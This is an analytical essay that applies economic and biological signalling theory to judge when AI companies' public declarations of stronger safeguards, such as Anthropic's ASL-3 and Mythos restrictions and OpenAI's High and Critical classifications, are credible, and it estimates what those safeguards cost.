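# When AI companies' declared safety escalations are credible signals

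## What a company declares when it escalates its safeguards

A declared escalation is an AI company's public announcement that one of its models has reached, or may have reached, a dangerous level of ability, and that stronger safeguards or limits on release now apply. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have made several such announcements since May 2025. The companies name fairly specific dangers, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or breaking into well-defended computer systems.

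Outsiders have good reason to want to know whether such an announcement is true, but they usually cannot check. The company ran most of the tests, knows how its safeguards work, and stands to gain or lose by what other people conclude. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies situations like this, where a buyer has to infer what a seller knows from what the seller does. The same reasoning helps outsiders judge when an announcement should change their minds about how dangerous the model is and how careful the company is.

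### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Long before a company declares an escalation, it has usually published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe protections for released models, but only nine contain capability thresholds, and only nine give conditions under which the company would halt a release. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

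A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied in May 2025 sets one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

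Under that policy, Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if it has a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. Staff then test the model at length and try to show that it falls well short of every threshold. If they cannot, the company acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. It upgrades the safeguards and tests again to confirm that the model does not need the next level of protection as well.

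The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to call the model safe. A company following such a rule escalates both when it finds a dangerous ability and when it can't rule one out, so an announcement could mean either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. In the passages that METR reproduces, High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while Critical covers abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits to not releasing a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

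Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own after the Hugging Face breach.

### Three declarations

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. These protections consist of filters to block help with the kinds of weapons just listed, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model required these protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

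Two months later, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. In the accompanying technical report, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said that it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry and had activated the matching safeguards. It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

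The third case is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

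Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos states in a footnote that the decision, unlike the earlier two, did not stem from the requirements of the company's own framework. The 2025 version of that framework listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under assessment but set no threshold for it. So a company can declare an escalation without having crossed a threshold it set beforehand.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, declared GPT-6 Astra Critical on cybersecurity grounds, the first time the company had declared a model Critical. OpenAI had earlier warned only that the model might reach that level. It released the model on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

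### Three claims in one announcement

Each of these declarations combines a claim about danger (the model is, or may be, able to do serious harm), a claim about safeguards (certain protections are now in place) and a promise (the company will keep the protections, or go on holding the model back). Each part needs to be assessed separately, because evidence that supports one can have no bearing on the others. ChatGPT agent is an example.

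The evidence for the danger claim comes from tests of the model, and the results OpenAI published were mixed. On 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, the new system scored no higher than earlier models. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, which probably exaggerates the improvement a little. OpenAI based its decision on a cumulative argument instead of any single score. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and gains that each looked minor can add up to crossing it. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it falls well short of demonstrating that this model had crossed the threshold.

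The safeguards claim has to be tested on the safeguards themselves, not on the model. OpenAI put two automated filters around the model. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a slower one, itself a reasoning model, judges whether the content is hazardous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, which included attacks that had fooled a previous version, the slower filter caught about 84 per cent of the hazardous material. About 65 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous, so it also blocked a fair amount of legitimate work. These figures give no evidence about whether the model is dangerous, because the same filter would score just as well if used with a harmless model.

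The promise is the hardest part to assess, because it concerns conduct that has not happened yet. Its wording can show how much the company has promised, which in these cases is often less than a quick reading suggests. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections. When it restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class at scale, once it had developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. By October 2026 it was offering qualifying security professionals a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, through a programme with three tiers of access. Wider access of that kind is compatible with the April statement, so an outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic kept its word has to ask whether the safeguards were ready.

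For the promise, then, the useful evidence is the company's record and whatever it would lose by going back on its word.

### Who is listening

A company makes a declaration to several audiences at once, and they are trying to learn different things from it.

Rival developers want to know how far ahead the company is and whether it is about to slow down. Investors and customers want to know how capable the product is and whether the new restrictions will make it less useful or less profitable. A government has to judge whether the danger calls for public action or whether it can leave the company to manage its own risks. Members of the public mostly want to know whether they are in danger and whom to believe.

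For example, Anthropic addressed nearly all of these audiences in its Mythos announcement. It invited other AI companies to help set standards. It told governments that they had an essential role, and that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. It told participating organisations that, once an initial $100 million in free usage ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. None of this shows that the warning was insincere. A company with a dangerous model and useful defensive work for it to do would probably also want partners, public support and payment. But a statement that hurts the company with one audience may help it with another, and anyone assessing how much a declaration hurts the company has to count both effects.

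### Signals, cheap talk and a refrigerator

A product warranty illustrates the standard vocabulary for such problems. A manufacturer knows whether its refrigerators are reliable, but a shopper does not. In signalling theory, the manufacturer is the sender and the shopper is the receiver. The manufacturer's type is the fact about it that the shopper cannot see, in this case whether it makes reliable refrigerators.

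Any manufacturer can print "built to last" on a refrigerator's box. The slogan is cheap talk, a message that costs the sender almost nothing and costs no more when it is false. A five-year warranty, however, costs an unreliable maker more than a reliable one. Suppose a repair costs $300, and one in twenty reliable refrigerators breaks down within five years, compared with one in two unreliable ones. The warranty then costs the reliable maker an average of $15 per machine and the unreliable maker $150. If shoppers will pay $60 more for a refrigerator with a warranty, the reliable maker gains by offering one and the unreliable maker loses. The warranty is therefore a costly signal, an action that informs observers because a sender of the wrong type would lose by taking it.

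When only reliable makers offer warranties, shoppers can identify them by the label. This is called a separating outcome. If courts stopped enforcing warranties, unreliable makers could offer them too and ignore the complaints. Every box would then carry the same label, and the label would no longer help anyone choose. This is called a pooling outcome. The warranty's value as a signal came from what it would cost an unreliable maker to issue one.

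When an AI company declares an escalation, it is the sender and the audiences above are the receivers. The types of company that matter most are the sincere company, which believes its warning and will maintain the safeguards it announces, and the opportunistic company, which makes the same announcement for the rewards but neither believes the warning nor maintains the safeguards. Whether a declaration lets the audiences tell the two apart depends on what each would gain and lose by making it.

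### The model's danger and the company's care

A declared escalation is more complicated than the refrigerator example. The shopper doesn't know how reliable the refrigerator is, but the manufacturer does. An outsider reading a declared escalation doesn't know how dangerous the model is or how much care the company takes, meaning its willingness to bear the cost of safeguards and keep them up. The company presumably has a fair idea of its own intentions, but it may not know how dangerous its model is. In both of the 2025 declarations, the company said as much.

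Readers easily mistake one of these facts for the other. When ChatGPT agent launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant the model could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats, a firmer conclusion than OpenAI had drawn. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, treats the same classification as a sign of precaution because OpenAI had made it without definitive evidence. NTI's reading fits OpenAI's statement better. Even so, one cautious classification at launch is weak evidence that OpenAI would stay careful once the safeguards became inconvenient.

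A more cautious company's declarations can be weaker evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. A very cautious company declares an escalation for all 20, and also for 40 of the 80 harmless models because it cannot rule out that they are dangerous. Only 20 of its 60 declarations concern a dangerous model, so a declaration should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent. A laxer company waits for firm proof and declares an escalation for 16 of the dangerous models and 4 of the harmless ones. Its declaration should raise the estimate to 80 per cent, but it releases the other four dangerous models without extra protection.

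A company that sincerely believes its warning can still be wrong about its model, and then it maintains expensive safeguards around something harmless. Another company, hoping to impress investors, might issue a warning it does not believe about a model that really could help someone build a weapon. It then lets the safeguards lapse when attention moves elsewhere. An outsider who tested only the model would find the second company's warning accurate, but would have no reason yet to trust that company with the model.

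## When a cost separates sincere companies from opportunistic ones

A declaration gives outsiders a reason to trust a company only if a company that didn't mean it would have behaved differently. The economist Michael Spence used the example of job applicants to work out when different types of senders behave differently.

### Spence's job applicants

An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and may need months after hiring to find out. The employer can see the applicant's education, and applicants choose how much of it to get. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer could infer productivity from education.

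In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Education doesn't make either more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive worker y in money and effort, and the more productive worker y/2.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is productive, and offers those people a wage of 2 and everyone else a wage of 1. Workers then have no reason to choose any amount other than zero or y*. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*, so he won't study if that is less than 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*/2, so he will study if that is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 by studying and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would get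 1 by not studying. Only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employer's belief, so the arrangement can last.

The difference in cost is essential. If education cost both groups y, any requirement that attracted one would attract the other, and the employer would learn nothing from it. But Spence also shows that the difference is not enough. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, three would cost the productive workers more than the higher wage was worth, and one would cost the other workers too little to deter them. A useful signal must be worth its cost to honest senders but not to imitators.

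Within that range, a bigger sacrifice doesn't make the signal better. A requirement of 1.9 sorts the workers as well as a requirement of 1.1, but leaves the productive ones with less. They may even be worse off than if the employer ignored education. In that case, if the two groups are the same size, everyone earns the average of 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 that productive workers keep when they have to get 1.5 units of education to prove themselves.

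### The price of cheating

Biologists faced the same problem in explaining the peacock's tail. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays are honest because they are a burden, and that a male who survives despite one must be strong. He later argued that all reliable signals must burden the signaller, and that the waste itself makes them convincing. He called this the handicap principle. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which each increase in display burdens weak males more than strong ones, and concluded that Zahavi was right. The principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

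Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In the model, weak males don't exaggerate, because they would lose more than they gained. The costs strong males bear for their honest displays don't keep the weak ones honest. The same conclusion follows if the types differ in what they gain. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, point to a model by Charles Godfray in which signals stay honest because high-quality senders benefit more from sending them. A signal can therefore separate types if the wrong type either bears a higher cost for sending it or benefits less from it.

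So an honest signal may cost its sender nothing. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals compete for food and each can claim, at no cost, to be strong. A weak animal that makes the claim may scare off other weak animals, but it also risks a fight with a strong one. If the fight would hurt more than the extra food is worth, weak animals admit that they are weak. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* presents a more general model in which honest signals can be free, or even benefit the sender, and remain stable. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* adds some experimental support. It reports a study that tested costs against trade-offs with human participants, and the result, as the title indicates, favoured trade-offs.

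Penn and Számadó are partisans in a long dispute, and they even call for the handicap principle to be retired. But their central point, that the cost to a would-be deceiver is what keeps a signal honest, doesn't depend on the evidence about peacocks. It is already in Spence's inequalities, where less productive workers forgo education because of what studying would cost *them*. Someone assessing a declared escalation should therefore focus less on how much the company spent and more on what the same announcement would have cost a company that didn't mean it.

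### A condition for declarations

The same reasoning yields a condition for AI companies. Take a sincere company and an opportunistic one, each deciding whether to make the same declaration. Let

- R be the reward for being believed, such as public trust or lighter regulation;
- C_S be what the safeguards cost the sincere company;
- A be the accident loss that it expects those safeguards to spare it;
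- C_H be what it costs the opportunistic company to appear to comply;
- p be the chance that someone exposes the pretence;
- F be the penalty that follows, whether in fines, lawsuits or lost business.

This section simply adds the costs together. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies rival states competing over AI, instead uses a separate game for each of four kinds of cost. Each company compares making the declaration with saying nothing and adding no safeguards, which is valued at zero.

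The sincere company gets R − C_S + A if it declares, so it will do so when C_S − A is at most R. The opportunistic company gets R − C_H − pF on average, so it will keep quiet when R is at most C_H + pF. (At exact equality a company is indifferent, and the condition assumes that it then does what separation requires.) Declarations separate the two types when

C_S − A ≤ R ≤ C_H + pF.

The reward has to be big enough to make safeguards worthwhile for honest companies, but too small to make the pretence and the risk of exposure worthwhile for dishonest ones.

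Suppose R = 10, C_S = 6, A = 4 and C_H = 1. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real company. The sincere company bears a net cost of 2 and comes out 8 ahead. Without any penalty, the opportunistic company comes out 9 ahead, so it makes the same declaration and gains slightly more from it. To deter it, pF must be at least 9. If the chance of exposure p is 0.3, the penalty F must be at least 30. If p is 0.9, a penalty of 10 is enough.

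The 6 that the sincere company spends on safeguards doesn't deter the opportunistic company, which never pays it. A company can publish a declaration without doing most of what it describes, whereas a worker has to do the coursework to get a diploma. More expensive safeguards could even make a declaration evidence of bad faith. If C_S rose to 15 and there were still no penalty, the sincere company's net cost of 11 would exceed the reward, so it would say nothing, while the opportunistic company would go on declaring.

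Conversely, the honest company may have no net cost. If it expected its safeguards to spare it 7 in accidents, it would gain 1 by installing them even if nobody believed the announcement. Its declaration would be just as informative as before, as long as pF was still at least 9. As in the biologists' correction, a declaration can be informative even when the safeguards are in the company's own interest.

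The necessary penalty depends heavily on the reward, R, and on whether the company keeps that reward once someone exposes it. A warning also has advertising value if it persuades customers or investors that the company's model is powerful, and this value adds to R. If it adds 5, the smallest penalties that deter the opportunistic company are as follows.

| Reward | Smallest F if p = 0.3 | Smallest F if p = 0.9 |
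|---|---|---|
| 10, kept after exposure | 30 | 10 |
| 15, kept after exposure | about 47 | about 16 |
| 10, lost on exposure | 20 | 0 |

The last row assumes that any exposure comes before the company collects its reward. The company then receives the 10 only if it escapes detection, so at p = 0.9 its expected reward is 1, equal to the cost of the pretence. Fast and reliable exposure can therefore replace a penalty entirely. But if exposure comes two years later, after the funding round has closed, the first row applies instead.

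A high penalty also has to fall on the right companies. Suppose an inspector wrongly accuses the sincere company with probability q. The sincere company's condition becomes C_S − A + qF ≤ R, so with the numbers above, qF can be at most 8. Deterring the opportunistic company still requires pF to be at least 9. If the inspector is no better than chance at telling the two apart, p equals q and no penalty can satisfy both requirements, and raising F would drive out the sincere company before the opportunistic one.

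The condition deters companies from pretending to have safeguards, but it doesn't stop a company from installing real ones for the reward while privately thinking the warning is nonsense. Such a company doesn't expect the safeguards to spare it any losses, so A is 0 in its calculation, but it still gains 10 − 6 = 4 by declaring and complying. Deterring this company too would require a reward R of no more than 6. When R is between 2 and 6, only a company that takes the danger seriously will find the safeguards worth installing. Above 6, a sufficient penalty can still assure outsiders that the safeguards exist, but the declaration no longer shows that the company believes its warning.

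Outsiders may not care much about a company's motive while its safety filters are profitable. If the model is in fact dangerous, the filters protect people equally well whether the company installed them out of conviction or for money. The motive matters when the reward disappears, because a company that never believed its own warning then has no reason to keep paying for the filters.

### What words alone can convey

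Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and the receiver want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. The paper also shows that, under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

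A simple example shows why a company can credibly report a broad range of danger when it can't credibly report an exact figure. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Readers want a response that matches the danger. The company wants a response 10 points stronger, perhaps because the attention is good for business, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the response and the one it wants. If companies could name exact figures, they would add 10, readers would learn to subtract 10, and companies would add more. But suppose readers recognise only two messages, "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above it. They respond at the middle of each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A company whose model is at 20 wants a response of 30, which is much closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low".

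Exaggeration fails here because it would provoke a stronger response than the company wants. If the gap in preferences shrinks to 2 points, the company can credibly communicate up to five ranges, but if it grows to 25, readers can learn nothing from words alone.

A bare warning about danger can therefore be credible when both parties want the same thing. When a company tells a software maintainer about a serious flaw, both usually want it fixed. A company's claim to be careful is harder to believe. Careful and careless companies both want outsiders to think they are careful, so a bare statement that "we take safety seriously" can't separate them.

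In practice, lying usually has a cost, such as the risk of an audit and a fine, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Sobel and Crawford's model and makes each further exaggeration more costly than the last. When the cost is very low, senders exaggerate greatly and many send the same messages. When it is very high, they come close to telling the truth. In between, nearly every sender overstates, and the receiver expects this and discounts every message. A sender who told the truth would lose out, because the receiver would discount that message too.

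In Kartik's model, the receiver can still work out the true position of senders at the lower end of the scale, since each overstates by a predictable amount. Senders near the top can't keep doing this because the scale has a maximum, so several send the same high messages and can't all be told apart. Some of this overlap remains however high the cost of lying.

If investors reward companies for seeming to have powerful models, companies have a reason to overstate danger, and the highest category on a danger scale is likely to contain models that vary a good deal in how dangerous they are. A company that mainly fears regulation would instead understate the danger, and the lowest category would be the mixed one. Readers therefore need some idea of which audience a company most wants to please before they can decide whether its warning is more likely to overstate or understate the danger.

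Kartik also notes that a firm can issue an earnings report, which is costly to manipulate, together with explanations that cost nothing. AI models' technical reports contain a similar mixture. Reporting a false test score is risky if someone else can rerun the test. A company can much more safely slant its claims about what the score implies for the world, so those claims deserve less weight.

### Signals that are hard to fake

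Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI developers. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" to mean any way developers convey that their technology, and how they build it, are good for society. This includes published principles, audits, test results and omissions, because outsiders can draw conclusions from anything they can observe. The paper offers a framework and gathers results from existing models, but it doesn't measure how actual AI companies behave.

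Rosenstock doubts that outsiders can ever detect a company's intentions, and recommends looking for signals that are difficult to send unless the claim is true. A gazelle has to be agile to leap high in front of a predator, but a harmless frog can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. Most signals fall somewhere between these two in how hard they are to fake. Attaching a cost to an easily faked signal can make it more reliable, as long as the cost isn't too high for honest senders. Rosenstock cites earlier work with Cailin O'Connor that modelled players who apologise after betraying a partner. Cooperation could evolve in that model whether false apologies were costly or hard to produce, but only if the same players met repeatedly and some of them risked accepting an apology.

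Rosenstock points out that companies can send cheap signals without changing their behavior much, while expensive signals may be incompatible with commercial success. In the condition above, a signal that is easy to fake has a low C_H, so a penalty has to provide nearly all the deterrence. A signal that is expensive to send honestly has a high C_S, and if C_S − A exceeds R, even well-meaning companies will not send it. The ideal signal has a high C_H and a low C_S. If pretending cost the opportunistic company 10, the reward of 10 would not tempt it even without a penalty.

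Some parts of a declaration are harder to fake than others. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, any would-be customer could check that it was unavailable, so the company couldn't have faked the restriction for long. Few outsiders could check that the more than 100 security controls it announced for Claude Opus 4 were all working. The sales restriction is therefore better evidence that Anthropic did what it said, but it isn't better evidence of motive, since a company might also hold back a product that was too expensive to run.

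AI may be making some signals easier to fake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a sender who can use AI to help produce the work that proves its quality. Honest senders stand out only if imitating them costs a weaker sender at least as much as it would gain by being mistaken for a stronger one. AI can lower that cost. Over some range, the weaker sender saves effort by using AI while the stronger sender still works by hand, and under certain conditions both produce the same thing. A long, polished safety report was once some evidence that a company employed people who had thought hard about safety. If a language model can write most of the report, C_H falls and the penalty for a false report has to rise to compensate.

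Rosenstock also explains how misleading signals can last even though audiences learn from experience. A grocer who sells 2 kilograms of rice as 5 will soon lose customers, but one who uses a vague measure such as a "bushel" can shrink it a little at a time. AI companies have many vague measures to choose from, and they know far more about their products than their audiences do. Even if the employees who draft a set of principles are sincere, outsiders may learn nothing from that about what the company will do once the principles become expensive to follow.

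### Burned money, honest mistakes and pooling

The condition shows why people shouldn't automatically take a large sacrifice as proof of good faith, as they often do. Suppose a company must also publicly burn a sum X to make its declaration believable. With the original numbers and no penalty, the sincere company is left with 8 − X and the opportunistic one with 9 − X, so as X rises, the sincere company gives up first. A rich company can easily pay X whether or not it is careful, so the payment is mostly a sign of wealth.

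Burning money can be informative when sincere and opportunistic companies value being believed differently. Kartik cites work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks in which burning money costs every sender the same, yet complete separation is possible if senders can burn enough. Suppose the sincere company puts the reward for being believed at 14 because it cares whether hospitals and power stations fix their software, while the opportunistic company still puts it at 10. The sincere company would then burn up to 12, and the opportunistic company no more than 9. A sacrifice of 11 would separate them because only the sincere company values being believed enough to make it.

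Even when sincere companies are perfectly separated from opportunistic ones, a sincere company can still be wrong about its model. The A in the condition is the loss that the company *expects* its safeguards to prevent, so a company that has misread its test results may put A at 4 when the true figure is zero. Better tests might correct this error, but penalties for dishonesty won't, because the company isn't being dishonest.

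The companies may also fail to separate. Spence found that his job market could settle into arrangements in which everyone makes the same choice. In one of them, the employer demands so much education that nobody gets any, so the employer never sees evidence that might change its mind. The equivalent for AI would be an audience so cynical that it ignored every declaration. R would fall to zero, the sincere company with its net cost of 2 would stop declaring, and the audience would never see an honest declaration that could prove it wrong.

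In another of Spence's arrangements, everybody gets the same modest education because the employer assumes that anyone without it is less productive. The requirement persists even though it doesn't help the employer tell applicants apart. Something similar can happen with safety frameworks. When only one company had published a framework, having one set that company apart. Now that a dozen companies have one and California requires large developers to publish theirs, a reader has to look at the contents to learn how the companies differ.

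Spence deliberately left reputation out because most job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one. AI companies are few, and the leading ones make declarations repeatedly. If exposure means that nobody believes a company's later announcements, the lost rewards form part of F. At p = 0.3, the necessary penalty of 30 equals the loss of three future rewards of 10, ignoring any discount for delay. A company that expects to make many more declarations has that much to lose. One that is about to run out of money, or that expects a single spectacular warning to secure its funding, may not. Past conduct is also useful evidence because a company can rewrite its policy but not its record of keeping promises. Spence distinguishes signals, which a sender can alter, from fixed characteristics, which he calls indices, and he notes that a person's service record can't be altered in retrospect.

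Some outcomes fall between full separation and full pooling. Biologists call them hybrid equilibria, and *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* compares them with Zahavi's account. Suppose that pF is only 4, so that pretending costs the opportunistic company 5 in all. If the audience believes declarations half the time, the expected reward is also 5, and the company is indifferent between declaring and keeping quiet. A sincere company still expects to gain 3, so it declares. Now imagine 100 companies, 30 of them sincere, and an audience that is undecided when a declaration is as likely to be sincere as not. The outcome is stable if all 30 sincere companies and 30 of the 70 opportunistic ones declare. Anyone who hears a declaration should then raise their estimate of the chance that the company is sincere from 30 to 50 per cent.

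## What heightened safeguards cost the company that adopts them

A company pays part of the cost of safeguards before it announces them, part every month afterwards, and part only if it breaks its word. The separation condition combines these into a single number, but their timing matters because an opportunistic company can most easily avoid the payments that aren't due yet.

### Four kinds of cost

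Political scientists classified these costs while studying threats of war. A government can threaten to fight over a border whether or not it would, so the other side looks for actions that only a government willing to fight would take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send such a signal. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands by committing himself in public, so that voters will punish him if he backs down. Such a commitment carries no penalty as long as he keeps it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't hold in every real case.

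In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that Fearon's two types differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its size depends on what the sender does later. Recombining these features gives two more types, which earlier writers had not distinguished from Fearon's.

Instalment costs come later, whether or not anyone challenges the sender. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing the base are instalment costs. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender recovers part of them by following through. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more convincing if they have already packed, because they would have to pack anyway if they left.

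*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four types to AI. The examples in this table are CSET's.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start, for good | Building facilities for testing models |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking a promise | Committing in public to test models |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Keeping account of the chips in data centres |
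| Reducible | At the start, but some of it is recoverable | Investing in models that people can interpret |

The sender of a signal can stop paying many instalment costs. A filter that checks every request costs money for as long as it runs, but the company can switch it off in an afternoon. Quek points out that such a signal may need tied hands to support it. If nothing happens to a company that drops its filters, only its intentions support a promise to run them for years.

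Reducible costs suit the separation condition well because only companies that keep their safeguards recover part of what they spent. Suppose being believed is worth 10 and a safeguard costs 12 to build, but a company can recover 8 by using it on later models. A company that keeps the safeguard has a net cost of 4 and comes out 6 ahead. One that builds it for show and then abandons it pays the full 12 and loses 2. This works only if outsiders can tell whether the company built the safeguard, since a company that merely claims to have built it pays nothing.

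Even a small reducible cost can be informative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of American personnel's families from the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Neither step was expensive by military standards or would have done much to help win a war. But both would have reduced American losses in a war, so they made most sense for a government that was ready to fight one.

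### How people react to each kind

Quek also tested whether people respond to these differences. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. Each participant read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They judged how likely X was to carry out its threat, and Quek scored the answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were as follows.

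| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For every type except reducible costs, a small cost was no more convincing than none. The averages were slightly lower, though that could be chance. This fits Fearon's conjecture that people take a half-hearted signal as a sign that the sender isn't willing to pay for a full one. A high cost made the threat more credible when it was sunk or when it tied X's hands. With instalment costs, the difference between paying 0 and 10 was too small to rule out chance. Reducible costs made the threat more credible at both levels. Quek suggests that people may find it natural for a country to act in the way that gets its money back.

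Comparing the rows too closely would be unwise, because the scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even when all four threats had a cost of 0. The wording of each scenario probably affected the answers. Participants also knew exactly what the signal had cost, which outsiders almost never know about an AI company.

The experiment measured people's beliefs, which can be wrong. In Quek's earlier games, senders with more resolve sank costs more often, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the costly signal as with it. So an audience can overlook an informative signal.

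If people judge AI companies the same way, they will tend to give them too little credit for safety filters, which are mostly an instalment cost.

### The bill for ASL-3

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in some detail the safeguards the company applied to Claude Opus 4 but quantifies very few of their costs.

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, which are language models that read requests and replies in real time and block dangerous ones. At launch they covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic wrote out which uses it prohibited and allowed, then generated artificial examples of each. Running these models takes computing power, and Anthropic called the overhead "moderate" without giving a number. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced the method, had reported an overhead of 23.7 per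 cent of the computing power needed to run the main model.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests. In the same research, they raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more per thousand requests. Anthropic said it had reduced such mistakes significantly before the launch. A biologist whose legitimate questions are repeatedly blocked may move to a competitor, so the company could lose more business than one would expect from the refusal rate. To limit this, Anthropic exempts organisations it has vetted from some of the blocking. Like Kennedy's evacuation, setting up the vetting procedure is a small preparation that makes most sense for a company that expects to keep its filters.

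Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Other controls stop unapproved programs from running on the company's devices. All this takes staff time, but Anthropic says many of the controls are standard practice at other companies. The controls are meant to keep out attackers including corporate espionage teams and terrorists. A company that had never thought about biological weapons would still want to stop competitors from stealing its most valuable asset, so it would probably have adopted many of these controls anyway.

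Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent range it had anticipated in its standard. That figure covers all security staff, whereas the staffing cost of ASL-3 includes only those Anthropic would not otherwise have hired.

Limits on outbound data are the most unusual control. The weights are large files, so restricting how fast data can leave the servers makes them slow to steal and gives the company time to notice. If the weights filled one terabyte (an invented figure), a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but would need almost four months at 0.1 megabytes a second. The first limits were only preliminary. Anthropic said that setting them up had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems and that this had made it better at detecting and responding to attacks,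 a benefit that offsets some of the cost.

The items differ a good deal in how useful they are as signals.

| Item | Could an opportunistic company pay less? | Can outsiders see it? | Would a company pay for it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Yes, by running weaker ones or switching them off | Partly, by trying to get past them | Partly, to avoid a scandal |
| Wrongly refused requests | Yes, by blocking less | Yes, because users notice | Probably not |
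| Security controls | Yes, by leaving them unfinished | Hardly, without an audit | Many of them |
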